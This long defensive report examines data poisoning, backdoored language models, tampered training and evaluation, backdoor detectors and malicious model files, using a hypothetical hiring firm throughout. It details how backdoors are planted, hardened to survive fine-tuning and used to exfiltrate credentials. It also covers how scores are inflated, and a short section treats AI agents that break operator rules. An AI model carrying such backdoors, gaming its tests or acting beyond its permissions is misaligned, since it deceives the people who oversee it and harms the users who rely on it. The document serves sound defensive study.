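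Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets and checked the prices of those for sale. By buying domains for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images. The researchers bought six domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

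To test whether poisoning a tiny share of a dataset would matter, researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. They could not change the captions, so they replaced images whose captions already suited the attack. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. Another version of the attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent, worked more than 90% of the time.

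Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month and copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page just before it is copied. The snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer removed it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that 6.5% of English articles were vulnerable to this attack, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

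A search for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack found none. The prices are from 2022 and 2023, and six of the datasets have since added a defence. The experiment is still the clearest evidence that poisoning a large dataset can be cheap.

### 250 documents

Carlini and colleagues followed the usual practice of expressing the poison as a share of the dataset. If an attacker must poison a fixed share, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because they train on so much text that even a tiny share amounts to a great many documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20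 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount.

Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

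The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold drop that had little effect on the result.

A smaller experiment is closer to what the screening firm does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again made little difference.

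The backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied makes a model produce gibberish, which is about the simplest kind of backdoor. They did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attempted a harder attack, a backdoor that would make a computer-operating model download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned only the first stage of training. They gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. The results below are for a trigger made of unusual punctuation.

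| Weights in the model | Poisoned documents | Share of training text | Prompts on which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

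Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the text predicts these results well. The same 50,000 documents worked far better on the middle model than on the other two, even though the smallest model had the largest share. Each row is a single training run, and three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at 0.1% had success rates ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%, so some of the pattern is probably noise. The attack could be much stronger with a different trigger. When Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a company's name, poisoning 0.1% of the text gave a 92.7% success rate on the largest model.

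These results mean that 250 is not a general threshold. They are consistent with Souly and colleagues, who had said that complex behaviour might need more poison. Hu and colleagues changed both the behaviour and the later training, so it is unclear which change raised the amount of poison needed.

Fine-tuning studies have found similar results. In *PoisonForge* (2026), attacks using 10 poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across twelve models, with no consistent link to model size. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes 36 pairs of models trained on 50 or 100 poisoned examples. The models in each pair differed only in how far each training step moved the weights, and all 16 successful attacks were on models trained with the larger steps. The screening firm therefore cannot look up a safe number of bad records.

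Some studies report results in a way that cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples or their number. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), success rose from zero to over 80% as the poisoned share reached 2%. But if the dataset stays the same size, the number of poisoned examples rises with the share.

### Why the difference matters to a defender

If an attack always needed 0.1% of the training text, poisoning the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment would take about 155,000 documents of the length they used. The attacker would need proportionally more documents as the training set grew, and a limit on how much any one source can contribute would stop most attackers. Spot checks would also work, because a random sample of 3,000 documents would contain about three poisoned ones.

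If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack, the same sample has roughly a 0.5% chance of containing any of them. The developer therefore has to screen every document, and the attack's success depends on how many poisoned documents get through. If a filter removes 90% of them, the attacker has to plant 2,500 for 250 to remain.

Ordinary data cleaning already provides some of this protection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many poisoned web comments would end up in a training set. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. When they swapped poison into saved copies of those pages, 71.9% of it survived text extraction, and 5.5% of that survived filtering. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts on random pages would succeed, so an attacker would need about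 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents.

That figure overstates the difficulty of the attack, because most of the loss comes from pages without comments, which an attacker would skip. For pages with comments alone, the number falls to 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300. Moderators and login pages, which the simulation left out, would raise it.

The fixed-number result also casts doubt on some official advice. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) released guidance on AI data security, written with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of the five, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), published the full text. One measure the guidance lists against poisoning is to add clean data until it "outnumbers" the poisoned examples, provided these are few. But the backdoor still worked in the largest model that Souly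 and colleagues trained, even though clean text outnumbered poisoned text in its training data by more than half a million to one.

Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues trained a small model to read handwritten digits. They gave it 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The model read a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. They suggest that the model could at first have linked the label 7 to the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, since all of them had that label. With the clean pictures added, the same shapes also appeared with their correct labels, so only the patch predicted a 7.

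The screening firm's genuine applicants could have the same effect. The seller's applicants are well qualified, so the model might learn from their success only that qualifications matter. But if similarly qualified people without the certificate failed their interviews, the certificate would better explain who succeeded. The firm therefore can't clear a suspicious batch of records by training a model on that batch alone, and has to mix in its other data.

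### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If even one character of the file changes, the hash changes too. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The maintainer of an image list can publish the hash of each image, and anyone who later downloads an image can recompute its hash and discard the image if the two differ. This defeats the expired-domain attack, as long as the maintainer computed the hash before the domain changed owners.

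Checking images against their original hashes also discards images that have changed for harmless reasons. Carlini and colleagues tested the check on a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, which can happen when a website simply resizes its pictures.

A more basic limitation is that a hash only compares a file with an earlier version of itself. If the seller's résumés are already false when the firm hashes them on arrival, they will pass every later hash check, and so will a false outcome that the firm hashes after the bribed recruiter enters it. For pages collected by a general web crawl, there may be no trusted earlier version to compare with.

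A digital signature also identifies who vouches for the data. The agencies want the original dataset signed, each revision signed by the person who made it, and the history kept in a signed record that people can add to but not alter. Such a provenance record does not show whether the data is truthful either. The agencies say the same of content credentials, a kind of signed label for media.

But provenance makes an investigation possible. If the firm became suspicious of the certificate, it could use a good provenance record to find the applications that mention it, the recruiters who judged them and the model versions trained on them. It could then remove those applications and retrain. The firm has an advantage over a developer who trains on the web, because it knows where each application came from. However, it does not know where the data behind its downloaded model came from, and that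 model may already contain a backdoor.

### Finding poison that looks normal

The agencies recommend using anomaly detection before every training run to look for records that differ statistically from the rest. It should easily find several hundred random tokens in a row. It would have more trouble with the poison that Hu and colleagues wrote as ordinary technical prose, such as a note on a software change that mentions the attacker's command in passing. With the file-path trigger, this poison succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, while more conspicuous poison that imitated a chat transcript succeeded on 3.2%.

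Clarke and colleagues went further by using lists of numbers. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it generate 5,000 lists, none of which contained any German. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on these lists and 100,000 clean ones, and it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the trigger name appeared. This version of the attack probably requires both models to start from the same weights, but no filter that checks one record at a time can be expected to stop it.

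The screening firm would do better to look at groups of records. In the example above, the certificate appears in about 1% of genuine interview records and in 6% once the seller's are included, a difference that no single résumé would reveal. The firm should also be wary of the agencies' rule of thumb that gradual change is probably natural drift and abrupt change is probably an attack, because a patient seller could spread the applications over a year. Someone who poisons a live system through its feedback could also work gradually.

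### Suppliers, labels, storage and scripts

Poisoned applications are not the only threat at this step. Ordinary controls deal well with some of the others and poorly with the rest.

| Threat | What ordinary controls achieve | What needs a newer control |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data from a supplier | Supplier checks and contracts make someone answerable | Provenance for each record, and filtering on arrival |
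| Compromised labelling | Access control and logs limit who can enter a label and show who did | Second opinions on a sample, and comparisons between labellers |
| Tampered storage | Access control, hashes and backups prevent, reveal and undo most changes | A check that ties each training run to an approved version of the data |
| Corrupted preprocessing | Code review and version control protect the scripts | Comparisons of the data before and after each script runs |
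| Leaked personal data | Encryption, access control and secure deletion protect the stored records | Masking before training, and limits on what a model can learn about one person |

The agencies suggest that buyers ask suppliers for a formal certificate that a dataset contains no *known* compromised data. This check is weaker than it sounds, because a supplier could honestly sign the certificate without having searched the data thoroughly.

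Labelling often involves outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate them, although there is less research on how practical this is. Access control doesn't stop someone with permission to enter labels from entering false ones. To catch the bribed recruiter, the firm could have a colleague judge a sample of interviews from the notes, without seeing the recorded outcome. It could also compare recruiters' pass rates and investigate if, for example, one recruiter passes 80% of the applicants with the certificate and the rest pass 20%.

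Protecting stored data is the part of dataset assembly most like ordinary software security. The main mistake is to keep the hashes next to the data, where an intruder can replace both. The agencies recommend that the training program verify the database's certificate before each run. If the check fails, the program should stop and the firm should audit the whole database.

A corrupted script can poison a dataset without adding anything to it. Of the ten genuine applicants with the certificate, eight failed their interviews. Suppose a cleaning script discards those eight, ostensibly because of a badly formatted date. Two successes remain, and the simple model's score for certificate holders goes from 0.2 to 1.0. A hash computed after cleaning would not reveal the deletion, because it would match the altered data. To detect it, the firm would need to keep the raw records. It could then count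 how many each script removed, broken down by outcome, or run an approved copy of the script on a separate machine and compare the results.

Personal data need protection from the moment the firm collects them, because a training set puts thousands of applications and interview notes in one place and engineers tend to make copies. Masking replaces names and other details with realistic substitutes, so a stolen copy does less harm. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise to limit what anyone can infer about one person, but this reduces accuracy somewhat.

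These protections can make poisoned data harder to find. Fifty applications that share a phone number or a referral link are suspicious, but masking would hide the connection. A permanent history of every record also conflicts with deleting an applicant's data on request. The firm can reduce both problems by giving each application a random identifier, using it in place of personal details in the training set and the permanent history, and keeping those details in a separate database. A few investigators could then look up the details when a pattern needs explaining, and the firm could delete an applicant's details without breaking the history.

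## Threats to training, fine-tuning and evaluation

The model can be faulty even if every record in the firm's dataset is genuine. An attacker may interfere with the training program, the downloaded model that the firm starts from, or the tests used to decide whether to release the result.

### Changing a model without touching its data

Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that ordinary intrusions into the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the research literature, provided the attacker can get access. For example, training counts every record equally only because the training code does so, and an attacker who can edit that code could make some records count more than others.

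In the simple model from the previous section, without the seller's records, two of the ten certificate holders succeeded and their score was 0.2. Suppose an engineer in the seller's pay changes the code so that the errors on those two successes count k times. For the ten certificate holders, training now minimises

2k(1 − p)² + 8p²

which is smallest at p = 2k/(2k + 8). With k = 10, the score is 20/28, or about 0.71, slightly more than the seller achieved with 50 paid applicants. The dataset still matches its hash, and everyone else's score stays at about 0.3.

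Someone who can edit the settings file could do similar damage. The file typically specifies which model to start from, which records to leave out, how far each training step moves the weights and which checkpoint to keep. An edit could make the run start from a different model or change the step size. In the experiment described earlier, planted examples took hold only in models trained with larger steps, so changing that one number might determine whether the seller's scheme works.

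Someone who controls the computer can edit the weights or replace a saved checkpoint without changing the code or settings. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests a weight-editing method that needs only 15 prompts. The resulting backdoor worked on 49% to 69% of triggered inputs in three small language models. But it cut the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary inputs to 70%, compared with 90% or more for most backdoors planted through training data, so a routine test would have revealed a problem.

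An attacker can also put a backdoor in the code that defines the model's computations. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a less common route than poisoned data or altered weights. Retraining adjusts the weights but doesn't change that code.

### One participant in a shared training run

Some organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Suppose the firm does this with nine other recruitment firms. Each keeps its applications on its own machines, works out how it would change the weights, and sends only that change, u, to a coordinator. The coordinator applies the average:

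w_new = w + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀)/10

A dishonest participant can send any numbers. Suppose the nine honest firms each send an increase of 0.01 for a particular weight, and the tenth wants the average increase to be 0.5. The tenth firm sends 10 × 0.5 − 9 × 0.01 = 4.91. The coordinator never sees any applications, so it can't use the data checks from the previous section.

The coordinator can cap the size of each change. With a cap of 0.02, the dishonest firm can move the weight by only 0.002 per round. But it can do so in every round, and the honest firms' changes will not counteract this if their data contain no information about the trigger. The coordinator could instead take the median change, here 0.01, and discard the 4.91. But this would also discard the change from an honest firm whose applicants really are different.

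### What ordinary controls do for a training run

Software teams often build their releases on an isolated machine that runs only approved code. The screening firm should train its model the same way, with no open internet connection and no way for engineers to log in during a run. The automation that starts these jobs needs protection too. Smith and Ingram describe badly configured automation at TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, that would have let an attacker create malicious releases.

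Code review should catch a line that treats the certificate specially, as long as the reviewers also see the settings. Separation of duties means the engineer who writes the training code cannot also approve it, start the run and release the model, so the seller would have to bribe at least two people. Logs record who started each run and who had access to the machine.

With some ordinary software, a second team can rebuild the program from source code and check that the two files are identical. This is harder with a model, because training on graphics processors can give slightly different weights each time, even with the same code and data. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering. McGraw and colleagues include poor reproducibility in their top ten risks, and warn about the consequences when nobody notices that a system can't be reproduced.

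The firm therefore needs a record of each training run, which should include the hashes of the dataset, the starting model and the finished weights, the versions of the code and libraries, all the settings, the machine, and the people who approved and started the run. With this record, someone else can repeat the run on another machine and compare how the two models score every past application. In the example above, the two models' scores would differ by about 0.5 for the ten certificate holders and hardly differ for anyone else. The comparison would miss a trigger that no past applicant had used. Repeating a run is realistic only for the firm's own fine-tuning, since repeating the original training of a large model would cost far too much.

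### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model file, which ordinary scanning tools look for, from a backdoor in the weights, which has no malicious code for a scanner to find.

One might hope that fine-tuning on clean data would remove it. But clean data do not contain the trigger, so no training record penalises the hidden behaviour. It changes only as a side effect of learning something else. Let L_B be the error on the backdoor task, which is low when the backdoor works. Let g_B be its gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and g_C the gradient of the error on clean data. One clean training step of size η moves the weights from w to w − ηg_C, and for a small step

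L_B(w − ηg_C) ≈ L_B(w) − η(g_B · g_C)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, it wears the backdoor away.

An attacker can exploit this before publishing the model. Cui and colleagues chose trigger words that made the two gradients more alike, raising their cosine similarity (which runs from −1 to 1) from 0.20 to 0.60. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor worked 70% of the time with ordinary trigger words and 100% of the time with the chosen ones. The formula does not fully account for the first result. The backdoor weakened even though a similarity of 0.20 is positive, probably because fine-tuning takes many steps and the gradients change along the way. Cui and colleagues also measured the gradients only at the model's last layer.

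Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether backdoors survive further training in models that write and run code. When a certain comment appeared in the code a model was reading, the backdoor made it send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. The researchers planted this behaviour with 2,345 pairs of examples. The examples in each pair differed in whether the trigger was present and how the model responded. Then, acting as an unsuspecting developer, the researchers fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on records of successful coding sessions and followed this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks. The attacker knew what kind of work the developer had in mind but had no access to the developer's data.

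They also tested a hardened version of the backdoor, which the attacker had trained further to make it stronger and more compatible with clean fine-tuning. The table shows how often each backdoor worked on 100 triggered inputs.

| Weights in the model | Backdoor | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Hardened | 21% | 22% |
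| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Hardened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Hardened | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor worked 100% of the time before fine-tuning, so clean training removed most of it. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but the test used 100 inputs, so the rise could be chance.

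Even a 20% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the same rate held at the screening firm and each attempt were independent, someone who sent ten differently worded applications would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

The largest model is a less convincing example of a *hidden* backdoor. The clean original solved 33.7% of a standard set of 300 programming tasks, while the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7%. A developer who compared the download with its advertised performance would have noticed the drop. The same comparison would have shown no drop for the smaller models, because their clean originals solved none of the tasks.

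Other studies also found that a backdoor's survival through fine-tuning depends heavily on how the attacker plants it. In one of Cui and colleagues' models, the success rate of an unoptimised backdoor fell from 87% to 4% after clean fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) put backdoors only in the parts of robot-control models that fine-tuning barely changes. After fine-tuning, they still worked 79.8% of the time on real robots and more than 90% of the time in two simulators, compared with 31.7% to 39.4% for an earlier method. This matters to the screening firm because its fine-tuning leaves most of the downloaded weights frozen.

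Efforts to preserve a model's skills can also preserve a backdoor. When fine-tuning a model, developers sometimes mix in clean examples of an earlier task so that the model does not forget it. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new tasks, the optimised backdoor worked 67% of the time without such examples and 100% of the time with them.

### How a bad model passes its tests

Suppose the firm releases a model only if it correctly predicts the outcomes of at least 80% of 1,000 test applicants. A new model is right about 75% of people it has never seen, so it should fail. But if 300 of the test records were also in the training set and the model memorised them, its expected score is

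(300 + 0.75 × 700)/1,000 = 82.5%

and it passes. An engineer might leak the records deliberately, but it can also happen when someone applies twice and ends up in both sets. Hashes will find exact copies. To find a rewritten résumé from the same person, the firm has to match applicants, which it can do with the random identifiers described earlier.

A test set also becomes less reliable if the firm uses it too often. If the firm tests 20 versions of the model that are all really 75% accurate and make independent errors, the best will score about 77.5% by luck. To guard against this, the firm can hold back a test set that the training team can't read and that evaluators use only for a final decision. ExecutiveGov reported that in July 2026 NIST launched a testbed programme that evaluates models on data held back in this way. The firm's own hiring records have an advantage over a public test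 because the publisher of the downloaded model probably never had them.

Someone who tampers with the scorer, the program that compares predictions with outcomes, can inflate the same model's accuracy without any leak. The model gets 750 of 1,000 predictions right, or 75%. If the altered scorer skips 80 of the 250 wrong predictions, supposedly because the files were unreadable, the measured accuracy rises to 750/920, or 81.5%.

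Ordinary software security practice helps a lot here, because the scorer is a short program that a reviewer can read, and separation of duties can keep the training team from editing the scorer or the test set. The firm should add a check with a known answer, such as a set of stored predictions that contains exactly 250 mistakes. The stored predictions should look like real ones so that a tampered scorer can't treat them differently. The firm should also keep the raw predictions from every evaluation so that someone else can recalculate the score.

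Even an honestly run test can be too narrow. If all the test applicants are people the firm chose to interview, the score is a poor measure of how the model performs on those the firm rejected. The firm may also test a different model from the one it uses. Firms compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, and Smith and Ingram describe research in which compression triggers hidden behaviour. The firm should therefore test the compressed version.

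### One input in a million

Let q be the share of inputs that contain a trigger, a the accuracy on ordinary inputs and b the accuracy on triggered ones. Overall accuracy is

A = (1 − q)a + qb

Suppose a model is right on 92% of ordinary inputs and wrong every time the trigger appears, which happens once in a million inputs. Then its overall accuracy is A = 0.999999 × 0.92 = 0.91999908. The backdoor lowers accuracy by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. With 10,000 test inputs, random variation in measured accuracy is about 0.27 percentage points, roughly 3,000 times as large. The test has only a 1% chance of containing the trigger.

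The firm would need about three million test inputs to have a 95% chance of including the phrase once. The single resulting error would be hard to notice among 240,000 ordinary ones. A real attacker would probably choose a phrase that never occurs by accident, in which case no random sample would be large enough.

Experiments show that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning with little effect on the model's accuracy. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggered a backdoor that made the model reveal its confidential instructions. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean original. One of Cui and colleagues' backdoored models scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart after fine-tuning on clean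 data, 94.30% against 94.04%.

The firm therefore has to look for backdoors separately. A simple test is to insert a phrase into each of 20 ordinary résumés and measure how much the scores change. Testing 5,000 certificates, schools and employers from past applications this way takes 100,000 runs, which is feasible. The test would reveal the seller's certificate and what Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans, which are false shortcuts that a model learned without an attacker. It would not reveal a secret phrase that has never appeared in an application.

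### How reliable backdoor detectors are

A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion different three-token phrases, too many to test each one as a possible trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shortens the search by using models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. Its scanner gives a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text in 510 different ways. The scanner collects phrases that recur and adds each one to ordinary prompts. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from usual, and the model gives it little attention while processing the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates actually changes the model's behaviour.

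The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These results are good, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. If a downloaded model passed the scan, the odds that it had a backdoor like the ones tested would fall roughly eightfold, since the scanner missed 6 of the 47 backdoored models.

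The bigger problem is that attackers can use backdoors that don't rely on a fixed trigger phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed phrases and acknowledge that a trigger can depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports a check of a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, which found only weak signs of the memorisation that the scanner needs. The screening firm's model produces scores rather than sentences or code, so the scanner would also need a new final step.

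Haselhorst and colleagues' method fine-tunes a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts where the two still differ. It ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they were, including a few groups chosen because they were close to the backdoor triggers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, its top ten scored between about 0.3 and 0.8 for eight models with planted backdoors, while a random order would score about 0.02. The ranking gives an investigator useful leads but does not establish whether a model is safe.

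Qin, Hua and colleagues had an easier task in one respect, because they knew what the backdoor did and only had to find the trigger. They found triggers based on meaning when they tested toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

Detectors also tend to do worse when someone other than their inventors tests them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found lower detection rates for two rival methods than the original papers had claimed. Their own scanner deserves the same caution until others have tested it on models they poisoned themselves. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) had already shown that changing how intensively a backdoor was trained could cut one detector's accuracy on one dataset from 100% to 0%.

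Reese and colleagues had the widest view, because their report covers several years of detection contests run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was fast but worked best on small models. Working backwards to find the trigger was slower but arguably the most successful approach. Methods that worked for images often failed for text, and nobody could remove a backdoor and be certain that nothing was left. Reese and colleagues say that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete". That seems right for triggers based on meaning, but Bullwinkel and colleagues' results suggest that it is too pessimistic for fixed phrases.

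Another approach is to flag suspicious inputs as they arrive, without changing the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores of 0.987 to 0.992 for how often a triggered input looks more suspicious than a clean one. But when triggers are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. A detector that Cui and colleagues tested caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones. At those rates, if ten of 20,000 applications were triggered, the firm would get about 2,000 false alarms and about ten correct alarms. The firm might still use the detector to decide which applications a recruiter should read before seeing the model's score.

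### When the model is the source of the threat

Incidents in 2026 showed that the system a developer is training or testing can itself be a threat. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October, deals with AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed and that break their operator's rules. It excludes actions caused by a deliberately planted backdoor. The ten voluntary practices build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and refer to its controls throughout. For example, they limit the agent to the access its task requires, which is a familiar rule for human users.

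## Threats to model files and software dependencies

The model that the screening firm downloads is a folder containing the weights and other files. A configuration file holds the settings a program needs to rebuild the model from its weights. The tokeniser cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. Many language models also come with a chat template, a small script that wraps each request in the format the model expects. Some folders include Python code for models whose design the standard libraries don't support.

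| Part | What an attacker could do with it | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Add a backdoor | Compare hashes with the publisher's, and test the model's behaviour |
| Configuration | Send the loader to the attacker's code | Read it, and forbid custom code |
| Tokeniser | Give the seller's certificate the token numbers of a respected degree | Compare it with the original |
| Chat template | Add praise whenever a résumé mentions the certificate | Read it, and compare it with the original |
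| Loading code | Anything a program on that machine can do | Review it, isolate it or refuse it |

An engineer can read or compare everything at this step except the weights, so ordinary software security applies more directly here than at any other step.

### Files that run code when opened

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*, a pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the object. One kind of instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. In a genuine model, the function might turn a block of numbers into an array, but in a malicious one it could run an operating system command that sends the firm's passwords to an attacker. The loader calls the function while opening the file, before anyone has used the model.

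SafeTensors, a file format from the model hub Hugging Face, stores only a model's weights and the labels needed to read them. It has no instruction for calling a function, so opening the file cannot run an attacker's code unless the loader has a bug. The format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because an attacker can change a weight from 0.013 to 0.019 and the file will still be valid and open normally.

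Researchers disagree somewhat about which other formats are dangerous. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists ONNX, HDF5 and several others alongside pickle as open to code injection. Kellas and colleagues are less worried about ONNX, because it can be abused only in specific settings and they knew of no real attack.

The danger of pickle has been publicly known since 2011, but the format is still common. Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle model, and those with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month in total. Some repositories offer the same model in both pickle and SafeTensors formats, so the firm has to make sure its loader uses the SafeTensors file.

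PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, now has a safer loader for pickle files, which by default blocks calls to any function outside a short approved list. However, Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories had a model that this loader would reject. Some library maintainers have responded by turning the protection off for their users. PickleBall, the researchers' tool, works out from a library's source code which functions its genuine models need and allows only those. It loaded 79.8% of 252 genuine models and blocked all 84 malicious ones.

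Updating the library may not be enough either. Smith and Ingram describe a "safe mode" in Keras, another machine learning library, that blocks code hidden in a model. An attacker can get around it by marking the file as coming from an older version of Keras, because the library still loads older files in the unsafe way.

If the model the firm wants exists only as a pickle file, an engineer can open it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, convert the weights to SafeTensors and throw the rest away.

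### Malicious models on public hubs

On 7 May 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model for removing personal details from text. According to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. A function in the script, named as if it performed an integrity check, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it on Windows machines to install a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

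The command was on another site, so the attacker could change it without changing the repository's files or their hashes. A weights-only format would not have helped, because users ran the script themselves.

The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker inflated these numbers, so they are a poor measure of how many people the repository harmed. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. OpenAI had released the genuine model only in late April, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), so many users may not have known which account to look for. Hugging Face removed the copy after HiddenLayer reported it.

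Hugging Face's loading library runs Python from a model's repository only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. The firm can avoid this route for malicious code by never setting the option. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million repositories, or 1.74%. The firm could therefore still use almost every model on the hub, though it would lose a few well-known ones such as DeepSeek-R1.

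In November 2026, researchers at the security company JFrog found fake models whose configuration files directed the loader to password-stealing code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that one of them had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

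Hugging Face scans uploads, but the results are hard to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reported that Hugging Face's partner Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 issues in 51,700 of them, about 1.3% of the models. These issues include anything unsafe or suspicious, so the figures don't measure the number of attacks. Hugging Face's scanner also flags a language model that Kellas and colleagues checked by hand and found harmless. Scanners miss real attacks too. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious pickle models that the hub had not flagged. When Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners on their collection, none reported anything in the code that runs on loading, probably because these tools mainly examine the weight files.

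### Attacks through the chat template

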